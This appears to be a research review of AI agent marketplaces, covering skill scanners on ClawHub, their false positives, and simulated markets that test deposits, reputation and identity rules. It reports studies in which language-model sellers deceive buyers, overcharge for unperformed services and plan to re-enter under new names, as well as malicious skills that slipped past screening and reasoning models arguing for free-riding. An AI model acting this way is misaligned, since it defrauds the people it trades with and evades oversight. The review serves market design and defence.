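The scanners also missed many problems together. About 24% of the skills that none of them flagged still needed review, on the same weighting.

In the participation model's worked example, a check had to burden exploiters twice as much as honest agents to keep the exploiter share from rising. If every flag were equally burdensome and these rates applied to exploiters and honest publishers, the ratio of exploiters' burden to honest publishers' would be about 3.3 for the language-model scanner, 4.7 for static analysis and 1.6 for VirusTotal. But a skill that needs review doesn't necessarily come from an exploiter, and VirusTotal probably does better against real malware than this test suggests. An exploiter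 with a disposable account also loses less from a flag than an honest publisher with a following.

The sample is also small and contains only skills that hadn't changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

### Reading the project around a skill

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills stored in GitHub repositories. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

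Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether flagged skills made sense within the software projects around them. For example, a skill that copies a user's files to a server looks alarming by itself but is normal in a repository for backup software. They randomly sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged as high risk, taken from Skills.sh, another marketplace and GitHub. An AI model read parts of the documentation and code for 2,887 pairings of a skill with a repository. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

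This suggests that many of the flags were false positives, but not necessarily 99.5% of them. The 15 include only cases where the repository itself looked suspicious. Another measure, which combined the project's maturity with how well it matched the skill, was low for 121 cases (4.2%). Two researchers inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% could still be malicious.

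The result doesn't apply directly to ClawHub either. Holzbauer and colleagues excluded ClawHub's skills from this step because the skills had no GitHub repository to read. ClawHub advises publishers to link to their source code where possible, and those links would make a similar check feasible. The analysis cost about one cent per skill, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Publishers with many skills are especially exposed to false positives. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one of the marketplace's scanners, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill. If flags were independent, a publisher with ten skills would have an 88% chance of having at least one flagged. An operator that suspended accounts over a single flag would therefore be most likely to suspend the honest publishers with the most skills.

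A skill's chance of being flagged can also change quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned by about early March. In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, it flagged 8%. The skills, VirusTotal's analysis or the way researchers counted its results may have changed. If VirusTotal's analysis changed, publishers could hardly have predicted how it would rate their work.

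### What false alarms cost an honest publisher

The company K-Dense maintains a free library of 163 skills for scientific work, such as genomics and medical imaging. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's scans of this library with a Cisco security scanner. A scan in August produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical, although the scanner rated 147 of the skills safe.

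Three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. They flag any skill that both reads a setting from the user's computer and contacts the internet. A skill that looks up records in a scientific database may have to do both to send the user's access key to the database. K-Dense had checked all 33 critical findings from a July scan and concluded that none was a real problem, but it had not yet checked those from August. An exfiltration rule outside these three had found one real problem, which K-Dense fixed.

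These errors are systematic, so the scanner will probably flag the same honest skills every time, and their publishers may have to defend the same code repeatedly. But systematic errors are easier to fix than random ones, because an operator can correct the rule or record that a person has already reviewed the skill.

Kassis and most of his co-authors work for K-Dense, so this is an honest publisher's own account rather than an independent audit. K-Dense also chose to run the scanner, and no marketplace removed the library because of its findings. The false alarms made work for K-Dense but evidently didn't drive it out, since the library grew from 154 skills to 163 between the two scans.

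A publisher on ClawHub, iret77, went further and removed all executable code from its skill to clear a flag, leaving only two text files. In a GitHub complaint, *False positive*, iret77 said that ClawHub had rated the skill suspicious because an earlier version contained scripts and server software. If the original code was safe, removing it is an example of the excess caution that unpredictable penalties can cause.

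Some flags on honest publishers are partly deserved. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through channels that weren't properly disclosed or protected. ClawScan rated it suspicious. A warning seems reasonable, because users needed to know about those channels, but a ban would have removed an honest publisher over a fault that could be fixed.

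### Have honest publishers left?

ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, according to Xiong and Zhang. By 14 July it had 68,096. But the growth had slowed sharply. Of the listings visible in June, publishers had created 26,229 in March, 14,994 in April, and a fraction of the March peak in May.

A fall in new products was also the largest effect of the GDPR on Google's app store. But the timing of the fall on ClawHub doesn't suggest that the checks caused it, since they were already running in early March, when Holzbauer and colleagues collected their results. Bug reports and proposed changes to OpenClaw's own code also peaked in March, which suggests that general enthusiasm was fading.

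Between the June and July counts, 1,601 listings (2.5%) disappeared. The rate was 1.5% for listings created by 20 March and 3.3% for newer ones. ClawHub may have removed more malicious skills among the newer listings, or hobbyists may have lost interest in them. Xiong and Zhang followed listings rather than publishers, so they can't tell whether a publisher left or just deleted a single skill.

The closest thing to a documented departure is the case of Haoyang Zhang, a developer who seems to have reduced his dependence on ClawHub without clearly leaving it. ClawHub delisted his popular skill, Capability Evolver, in early 2026 after an allegation against it. According to CoClaw, a small site that covers OpenClaw, Zhang responded by stressing the danger of depending on one platform. EvoMap, a separate platform associated with the skill, lists an origin story headed "From Platform Dependency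 to Evolution Protocol". But a saved copy of ClawHub's *Evolver* page shows the skill on offer, with a suspicious rating and 474 current installs. The page mentions EvoMap's web address, so it probably dates from after EvoMap began.

The developer blog Rotifer reports that two of ClawHub's three most downloaded skills disappeared from its download service after they were rated suspicious. Under OpenClaw's announced rules, skills with that rating stay available. ClawHub may have changed its policy or had another reason to remove them, or the publishers may have withdrawn them.

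### Have banned publishers returned?

There is better evidence that exploiters use several names. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills in a February study for the security company Snyk. They saw bad actors republish the same malicious skill under new author names but did not connect those names to earlier bans, so an exploiter may have held several accounts from the start.

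Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts. This shows that some exploiters got past screening for a time, but not whether they returned after the bans.

A banned publisher could probably return easily. ClawHub identifies publishers by their GitHub accounts, and a new account is free, although Holzbauer and colleagues note that registration can't be automated. The publisher may not lose much reputation either. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so a newcomer's skill looks much like most others. The same lack of feedback makes it hard for an honest publisher to build a record that would outweigh a mistaken warning.

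Researchers have documented conditions under which enforcement could drive publishers off ClawHub, but nobody has documented publishers leaving for that reason or counted how many banned publishers came back.

ClawHub is best placed to look for both, because it holds owner information for 99.8% of its listings and knows which accounts it has banned. Outsiders have less data than they did in March, because during Xiong and Zhang's study the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped providing the text of users' comments.

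## What happens when AI agents trade under different rules in experiments?

A researcher who simulates a market can record what every participant does and run the same market with and without a rule, whereas outsiders can't tell whether honest publishers have left ClawHub. To test whether enforcement drives out honest sellers, the simulation has to let them leave and the rule has to burden them. The main market experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't meet both conditions, but they show how language-model agents respond to deception, liability, reputation and sanctions, and therefore whether a rule is likely to hurt exploiters at all.

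### One deceiver behind many sellers

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a used-car market in which language models play 12 sellers and 12 buyers for 50 rounds. Sellers know how good their cars are, while buyers see only a description, a price and the seller's reputation. Each buyer looks at up to five listings a round and can bid on one or pass. One deceiver runs up to nine of the sellers, each with its own name and writing style. It sells only poor cars, worth $5,000 each to a buyer, and describes them as better ones.

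The experiment lets the deceiver return under new names. A seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When one of the deceiver's names falls below 0.3, the deceiver drops it and starts a new one at 0.8, so newcomers don't start at the disadvantage Friedman and Resnick described.

The sellers all ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Karten and colleagues tried Gemini, Claude and GPT models as buyers and ran each version of the market three times.

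| Sellers run by the deceiver | Deceiver's share of revenue | Bids per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | Under 5% | About 10 |
| 9 of 12 | 10% to 17% | About 6 |

Buyers avoided most of the deception. The three honest sellers shared at least 83% of the revenue, so even with nine names, the deceiver earned less in total than the average honest seller. But bidding fell by about 40%. Some of that drop is the lost trade Akerlof warned about, and some may just be because only three sellers had decent cars to offer.

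Karten and colleagues then told buyers to be more sceptical, for example by checking whether a price made sense for the claimed quality. With six deceptive sellers and Gemini buyers, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30% while trade stayed at a similar level. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The change applied to buyers, so honest sellers had no compliance costs.

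Honest sellers couldn't leave the market, even if buyers stopped buying. In another market that Karten and colleagues simulated, five firms sold identical goods for 365 days and closed permanently if they ran out of cash. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the Gemini firms and 67% of the GPT firms went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting one another below cost, but none of the Claude firms did. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all of them were instructed not to sell below cost. A rule that makes prices easier to compare might therefore drive firms out even if it costs nothing to obey. These firms were all equally honest, so the bankruptcies don't show whether exploiters would have lasted longer.

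### When the seller decides what the buyer needs

Someone who pays a mechanic for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one was fine, whereas someone who buys a bad car soon finds out. Economists call services like the gearbox replacement credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for such services with four sellers and four consumers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

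Each consumer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

With no rule in force, a seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In single-round markets, sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff asked about 7 for the expensive treatment. A consumer who expects to pay 7 for the cheap treatment gains 3 if the problem is small and loses 7 if it is big, an average loss of 2, so consumers stayed away and the market collapsed.

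Under liability, sellers had to solve every problem but could still overcharge, and all the consumers took part. The self-interested sellers charged 8 for everything, which left each consumer with 2, only slightly more than they would have got by staying out.

This strongly supports guaranteeing a result, but it gives weaker support for fining sellers who fail to deliver one. The simulation made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved. A real seller could leave it unsolved and then have no money to pay the fine, or come back under another name.

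Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, with 15 runs of each version. Prices fell and most consumers entered, but sellers cheated nearly all the time unless instructed to care about others. Reputation here meant only that consumers could recognise a seller they had used before. It raised consumers' average earnings per round from 1.61 to 2.87 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered them from 2.50 to 0.87 when sellers were instructed to maximise their own payoff. In the latter case, consumers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them, apparently because the prices looked low.

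The verifiability rule required sellers to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Its results are more informative about who would stay in a market. The table shows what the average seller earned per round in the 16-round markets without reputation.

| What the sellers' instructions said to care about | No rule | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 2.04 | 0.69 |
| Their own payoff | 1.31 | 0.54 |
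| Fairness between seller and consumer | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Total payoff of seller and consumer | −0.82 | 0.31 |

Sellers in the top two rows left almost every big problem unsolved, while those in the bottom two rarely did. Without a rule, only cheating was profitable, so honest sellers would have been the first to leave if the simulation had allowed it. Under verifiability, the sellers who cared about fairness earned the most. The rule made one kind of fraud impossible rather than punishing anyone, and this changed which sellers had the best reason to stay.

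When sellers had no stated goal, the rule also cut the market's share of the possible gains from 47% to 9%. In the human experiment that Erlei and Meub copied, the same rule raised that share from 13% to 34%. Each simulated market contained only one type of seller, so honest sellers and cheats never competed for the same consumers.

### Choosing an AI system when some are secretly poor

People have similar trouble judging AI systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a photograph showed skin cancer. They could make each decision themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to make it for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were poor, depending on the group, and participants didn't know how many.

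Some groups saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the poor ones. If six systems are poor, a person who picks at random gets the right answer 45% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 55% that people were likely to manage alone. Ignoring the four systems with low scores raises the person's accuracy to 65%. A partly informative score can therefore make a market worth using when people would otherwise do better to avoid it.

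With the label, participants got about 1.2 more answers out of ten right when three systems were poor, and about 0.8 more when six were. They didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems when they did. With nine poor systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Partial disclosure may therefore work best before most good providers have left.

Thirty of the 330 people faced nine poor systems and one good one, but had complete information, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They still let it decide only 58% of the time, so even perfect disclosure might not bring honest providers all the customers they deserve.

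People in this study could refuse to use any AI, but the AI providers couldn't leave the market. Erlei and colleagues explain how falling prices would eventually push good providers out, but they kept prices and the mix of systems fixed in the experiment. The labels were also free and impossible to forge, which ruled out the two most likely ways for a disclosure rule to hurt honest providers.

### Telling agents which model they are dealing with

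Disclosure can also give agents a reason to avoid one another. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a job market for 25 agents, five on each of five inexpensive models from different developers. The agents post tasks such as data analysis, bid on one another's tasks and judge the results. A customer has to pay at least half the agreed price and decides after seeing the work whether to pay the rest. The researchers ran each version of the market ten times, with 24 rounds per run.

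Overall, each task completed through trade created 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as a task agents did themselves. But customers underpaid for 14% of adequate work, partly because they had trouble judging work of middling quality.

Liu and colleagues then told the agents which model family each potential partner belonged to. Agents began to favour partners from their own family, and trade between families dropped sharply. This was the largest effect of any change the researchers tested, but the quality of the work and the agents' wealth did not improve as expected.

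Gray Swan's tests found that some models cheat far more than others, so knowing a partner's model could help an honest agent avoid being cheated. But the agents in Diagon sorted themselves by similarity instead. An operator that requires agents to reveal their model could end up shutting honest agents out of useful trades, much as websites shut out crawlers that give their real names.

Every six rounds, the market in Diagon removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Agents can't choose to leave. Those that had paid their contractors more fully tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44, so the market probably removed stingy agents more often. This doesn't prove that paying more fully made agents richer, because some models may be better at both paying contractors fully and making money.

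Liu and colleagues also tried removing three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate. Work quality and agents' wealth both fell. The researchers removed agents for poverty rather than misconduct, so the experiment didn't test bans. But the result suggests that operators should worry about high turnover even when the weakest participants are the ones leaving.

### Mediators, contracts and sanctions

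*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares a wider range of rules. Its market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, with prompts saying that they owe the other agents nothing. Each agent can produce one of three goods but benefits only from the other two. Producing a unit lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of a good it needs raises its payoff by 3. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each needed good therefore gains 6 − 2 = 4. A cheat accepts the other agent's goods and delivers nothing.

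In the simplest version, agents could only talk and warn one another. The seven others each added one mechanism:

- a public reputation score
- binding contracts, with a penalty of 6 for a breach
- mediation
- warnings and escalating penalties from a central authority
- the option to cut ties with a trading partner
- the option to pay to punish another agent
- a complaints procedure

Ng and Shen ran each version for 200 rounds and gradually added up to 16 agents programmed to cheat. Mediation performed best. It lets both sides hand a trade over to a neutral program, which carries it out according to rules the agents voted for. If both do, a cheat can't take goods without delivering. Penalties fail mainly because cheats have no money or return under new names, but this protection works in both cases.

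The reputation score changed much more slowly. Each new score was nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the latest result, counted as 1 for a completed trade and 0 for a theft. An agent with a perfect record could steal six times in a row and still have a score above one half.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with cheats controlled by a language model, improving their prompts over six versions. The best attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued. Ng and Shen tested only mediation this way, so another mechanism might have withstood such attacks equally well. Agents could refuse to trade, but they couldn't leave for another market.

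Ng and Shen describe other experiments with broadly similar results. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested six families of language models in four games that reward cheating. All six cheated when there was no formal mechanism, and contracts and mediation did the most to restore cooperation. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents had reputations and could cut ties with cheats. This kind of exit is useful because honest agents can leave exploiters without leaving the market.

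*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to letting agents opt out of a rule. It let language models choose between groups with and without sanctions. Gürerk and his co-authors had earlier given people the same choice, and nearly all the people ended up choosing sanctions.

Language models were less consistent. According to Ng and Shen's summary, ordinary models contributed between 69% and 94%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed between 27% and 63%, and their written reasoning included explicit arguments for free-riding. The reasoning models were OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which newer models have since replaced. An operator therefore can't assume that agents will volunteer for enforcement because people did. But contribution rates don't show whether generous or selfish agents were more likely to avoid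 the group with sanctions, which we would need to know to detect enforcement-driven exit.

### Agents that trade for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings over the messaging service Slack, without human intervention during the bargaining. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model, Haiku, handled the sale and for $65 when the stronger Opus did. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. If owners can't tell that their agent is poor, they have no reason to pay more for a good one, so developers of good agents, like owners of good used cars, can't get a price that reflects quality.

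Zoë Hitzig and colleagues ran Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. When an agent and its owner ranked the same ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues report that 201 people took part and that 85% of the shortfall from the best achievable result came from agents' imprecise knowledge of what their owners wanted.

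Citing this work, Chen and colleagues write that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules for registration, rate limits and failed deals. All three kinds of rule could affect which agents stay. Registration makes it harder to re-enter but also harder to join. A rate limit caps how often an agent can act, but it restrains an exploiter with hundreds of copies only if it applies to the owner rather than to each name. A rule on failed deals determines whether the honest side bears the loss when the other side doesn't deliver.

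Project Swap can't show which of these rules work. Hitzig and colleagues replayed each market dozens of times with different models and instructions but didn't change the trading rules. Also, the participants were coworkers giving away books, so they had little reason to cheat one another or to leave.

### How far to trust a few simulated markets

Many of these results come from very few runs. In Agent Bazaar, no Claude firm went bankrupt in the three runs where customers compared three sellers. But a market with a 60% chance of at least one bankruptcy per run would still have none in three runs about 6% of the time. Diagon's ten runs are more reassuring, since an event with a 30% chance per run would be absent from all ten only about 3% of the time.

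Ng and Shen's 18 traders are copies of one model, so they are likely to share blind spots. Running the experiment more times wouldn't make the agents more varied. A real marketplace would contain agents from many developers, and a trick that fools one might not fool the rest.

The researchers also largely decide how honest the agents are. One prompt in *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, combines an instruction to pursue the owner's interests with the instruction "Do not lie." In Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets without rules or reputation, sellers left 99.8% of big problems unsolved when they had no stated goal, but only 1.7% when instructed to care about fairness. Simulations are therefore useful for comparing how a rule affects honest and dishonest agents, but they can't show how many of each a real market will attract.

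Findings can also change when the simulated traders are more realistic. Chen and colleagues simulated a market for bets on future events and compared continuous trading with a rule that collects orders and settles them together at one price. With simple programmed traders, the new rule turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. When Claude agents read the news and formed the forecasts, the rule still improved the market as a whole but no longer protected the slow traders. An operator who relied on the simpler simulation would have wrongly expected the rule to protect them.

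## Which marketplace rules would keep honest agents in and harmful ones out?

A marketplace operator can only change how burdensome honesty and cheating are, while a researcher can set how honest simulated traders are. In the participation model, some rules raise the exploiter's burden, some lower the honest agent's, and some raise both.

### A deposit needs an accurate check

The check in the earlier example left 48 honest agents and 17.5 exploiters. Suppose the operator also makes every agent post a deposit of 300, which the agent forfeits whenever the operator sanctions it, rightly or wrongly. A sanctioned honest agent then loses 400 instead of 100, and a sanctioned exploiter loses 350 instead of 50. The operator still sanctions 10% of honest agents and 30% of exploiters.

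| Rule | Honest burden | Exploiter burden | Honest agents who stay | Exploiters who stay | Exploiter share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 40 | 25 | 48 | 17.5 | 26.7% |
| Deposit of 300 added | 70 | 115 | 24 | 8.5 | 26.2% |
| No deposit, but compliance cost cut to 10 and false positives to 2% | 12 | 25 | 70.4 | 17.5 | 19.9% |
| Deposit, and compliance cost cut to 10 | 50 | 115 | 40 | 8.5 | 17.5% |
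| Deposit, and false positives cut to 2% | 38 | 115 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 14.6% |
| Deposit and both cuts | 18 | 115 | 65.6 | 8.5 | 11.5% |

The deposit alone drives out about half of both the remaining exploiters and the remaining honest agents, so the exploiter share hardly changes. Making the check cheaper and more accurate brings honest agents back but removes no exploiters. With both changes, the exploiter share falls to 11.5%, below the 20% at the market's start.

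A scanner's accuracy is worth more when agents have a deposit to lose. Cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 2% saves the average honest agent 8 without a deposit and 32 with one. An operator should therefore make its scanner more accurate before it asks for deposits.

A deposit also penalizes exploiters who could escape a fine. The operator already holds the money, so it can collect even if the exploiter owns nothing else, and an exploiter who returns under a new name has to post another 300. But the table leaves out the cost of tying up the deposit, which can be large for a small developer.

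### Identities that outlast a ban

Without a deposit, a banned exploiter loses only what it costs to replace the old name. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured part of this cost by having an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. At that rate, a seller with $1,000 in sales loses about $81 by starting again, which won't deter anyone who can earn more than that by cheating. One or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

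*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which would make names harder to replace by linking an agent or its actions to a person or company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) would make this a condition of entry to markets where many agents combine their skills. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. If an exploiter ran 500 copies, the marketplace could then ban one owner instead of 500 names.

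*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says that AI agents do not yet have the identity and registration systems that human markets rely on. It points out that even credit rating agencies could not work without these systems.

The main objection is privacy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to danger and discourage whistleblowing. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent. To prevent re-entry, the intermediary would only need to tell the marketplace whether an applicant was already banned.

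This protects a dissident from the public but not from the intermediary, which could leak the information or refuse to register someone. An operator could limit both dangers by accepting several intermediaries and requiring identification only where a skill could do serious damage. Anyone could then publish a skill that formats text anonymously, but not one that reads email.

Criminals could still register with stolen documents, but each return to the marketplace would cost them more. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the cost of identity verification, which would reduce the burden on honest developers.

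### Making false claims cost more than they earn

A lasting identity lets a buyer see who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent is any good. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the main protocols agents use to advertise their skills have no field for an agent's success rate. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same advertisement.

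Mittal's basic condition for telling them apart is that overclaiming must cost more than it gains. In the full version, *g* is what an agent gains when buyers believe it is reliable, *c_H* is what a reliable agent pays to prove it, and *c* is the additional cost for an unreliable agent to fake the same proof. A separating equilibrium exists if and only if

*c_H ≤ g* and *c > g − c_H*

Suppose buyers pay 40 more to an agent they think is reliable, and passing a test costs a reliable agent 10. The test works if faking it costs an unreliable agent more than 40 in total.

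A harder test can satisfy this condition and still be bad for honest agents. If passing cost a reliable agent 35 and faking cost just over 40, the test would separate the two groups, but the reliable agent would keep only 5 of the extra 40. A developer who had to spend 20 to make an agent reliable would no longer find it worthwhile. Mittal proves that developers invest in reliability only when it costs them no more than *g − c_H*, which is 5 here. An operator should therefore choose tests that are hard to fake but cheap to pass honestly, such as a sample task from the agent's advertised speciality.

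Reputation can supply part of the cost of faking. Mittal estimates that an agent caught overclaiming loses future income worth roughly

*δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g*

where *p* is the chance of detection in each period and *δ* is how much the agent values income one period later, compared with income now. If *p* is 30% and *δ* is 0.9, the loss is 2.7 times the gain from overclaiming. If *δ* is 0.5, the loss is only 0.3 times the gain. For an agent that can take a new name whenever it likes, the loss disappears.

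Mittal therefore concludes that the protocols alone may be unable to solve the problem when identities are disposable or when nobody can check the work, as with a business strategy that will take five years to succeed or fail. In a simulation that accompanies the proof, investment in reliability collapses without tests, but with them 58% of providers end up investing. The simulation uses invented costs and no language models, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

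Many overclaims are mistakes rather than lies, as in Mittal's example of an agent that confidently misreads a contract because its model is too weak for the job. Taking a deposit for every such mistake would punish honest developers whose agents are usually right. Mittal would instead have agents advertise a success rate, such as 91% on a named test, with a warning that accuracy falls on long documents. One wrong answer wouldn't contradict that claim, but 20 failures in 100 similar tasks would. The rate would expire when the developer changed the underlying model, so frequent updates could make honest compliance expensive unless retesting was cheap.

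### Deposits that back a single claim

An operator can attach a deposit to a particular claim instead of requiring one from every seller. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested this with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the experiment in detail.

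The participants acted as buyers, and software ran the sellers, which advertised every product as good. A good product cost the seller 6 to make and was worth 14 to the buyer, while a poor one cost 2 and was worth 6. Half of the buyers saw only ratings. The other half could also see whether a seller had backed its claim with a deposit, which a cheated buyer could win for a small fee.

| Seller's strategy | Price | Production cost | Deposit lost | Profit |
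|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, no deposit | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Good product, deposit | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Poor product, deposit, buyer challenges | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor product, no deposit | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Sellers who offered a deposit did better by being honest. But selling a poor product without a deposit was still the most profitable strategy, as long as someone bought it. The rule worked only if buyers became wary of sellers who didn't offer deposits.

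According to a working paper by Mehta and colleagues, the deposits limited deceptive strategies and penalised cheats without affecting honest sellers' sales or profits. Products with a deposit also made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier in a seven-round game. This matters for honest newcomers, who otherwise have to build a reputation before anyone trusts them.

The working paper also reports that deposits were nearly twice as effective as reputation at increasing sales, but the reputation figure is for one extra net positive rating. Two extra ratings would have had about the same effect as having a deposit.

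Deposits worked even though sellers could change their brand after every round at no cost. But an infallible judge decided every dispute, so the experiment left out wrongful forfeitures, which in the example above determine whether a deposit lowers the exploiter share.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing both buyers and sellers. When sellers could back their claims with deposits, sales of misdescribed goods fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. In the market without deposits, 63% of sellers' responses to questions about their plans showed an intention to return under a new identity.

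A seller earned 6 by misdescribing a poor product and 4 by honestly selling a good one, and the deposit was 8, so honesty paid better once buyers challenged more than a quarter of the false claims that carried deposits. Checking each purchase cost a buyer only 1, but far fewer buyers would bother if a challenge took a week of correspondence.

Deposits worked less well when Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about a price war. Sales of misdescribed goods then averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without. With five runs of each, chance could easily explain that difference. When the messages were about higher platform fees instead, misdescribed sales fell to zero with deposits. Sellers under severe competitive pressure may take risks they would otherwise avoid, although prices in the simulation were fixed.

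The main cost of a deposit to an honest developer is often raising the money. If borrowing costs 10% a year, a deposit of 300 adds 30 to the burden. With the cheap and accurate check, this reduces the number of honest agents who stay from 65.6 to 41.6. If exploiters face the same borrowing cost, their share stays below 12%, so an operator watching only that share would miss the loss of 24 honest agents. If exploiters have idle cash and bear no extra cost, their share rises to 17%.

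To avoid excluding small developers, an operator could make the deposit proportional to the damage a skill could do. Tomašev and colleagues would require deposits only for high-consequence tasks. They also propose insurance, with premiums that reflect an agent's assessed risk. A careful developer with little cash could then pay a small premium instead of posting the whole deposit, if the insurer could tell the developer was careful.

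An operator that keeps forfeited deposits profits from its own false positives. Tomašev and colleagues propose sending the money to the injured party or an insurance pool instead. But buyers who could receive a deposit may invent complaints, which is one reason to charge a small fee for each challenge and refund it if the buyer is right.

### Limited access at first, and a fast appeal

Limiting what new agents can do reduces what an exploiter gains from each new name. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) recommends running sensitive actions in a restricted mode by default, with controls against rapid repetition. For example, a new email skill might be allowed to draft messages but not to send 10,000 of them.

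In the example, exploiters' gains run from 0 to 200. If limits on access halved those gains without affecting honest agents, no exploiter could gain more than 100, and all of them would leave because the deposit and the check together impose a burden of 115. Real limits would also affect some honest agents, such as a bookkeeping skill that needs to read files from its first day, and a patient exploiter could behave well until the limits end. The operator should therefore lift each restriction after checking the risk it addresses, not just after a waiting period.

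Appeals lower the honest agent's burden by reversing wrongful sanctions. They would have to reverse four out of five to cut false positives from 10% to 2%. Exploiters would appeal too, and if a fifth of those caught won, the effective detection rate would fall from 30% to 24%, and 10.6 exploiters would stay instead of 8.5. With the cheaper check, the exploiter share would be 13.9%, so an imperfect appeal system would still be much better than none.

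A month-long appeal doesn't help a developer who can't earn anything in the meantime, but the operator also can't let a skill suspected of stealing passwords keep running for that long. The operator can address both problems by blocking the dangerous action immediately and taking the developer's deposit only after the appeal. If a scanner flags a skill's network access, for example, the operator could disable that access and leave the rest of the skill on sale.

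Tomašev and colleagues propose a harsher sequence, in which an agent that breaches trust could immediately lose its credentials and have its deposit frozen. They also suggest hiding the exact thresholds that trigger intervention, because agents will learn to stay just below published ones. Hiding the thresholds makes evasion harder, but it also makes honest developers cautious about useful features. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules, keep the test cases secret and tell a flagged developer exactly which behaviour caused the flag.

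### Protection for agents that tell the truth about themselves

Disclosure puts an honest agent at a disadvantage if others use it to exclude the agent, as Amazon could have done with Perplexity's shopping assistant. A marketplace operator can reduce this disadvantage by promising not to reject or slow down an agent merely for disclosing what it is. Chan and colleagues suggest going further and giving agents separate channels with looser limits than pages built for people, so that disclosure would help an honest agent do its job.

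However, a promise by one marketplace wouldn't bind other websites, and disclosure has its own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use agents' identifiers to find valuable targets. Agents may also avoid partners built on other models, as they did in the Diagon simulation. An operator could therefore require agents to disclose their owner and model to it, but tell buyers only that they are dealing with an agent and how well it has performed.

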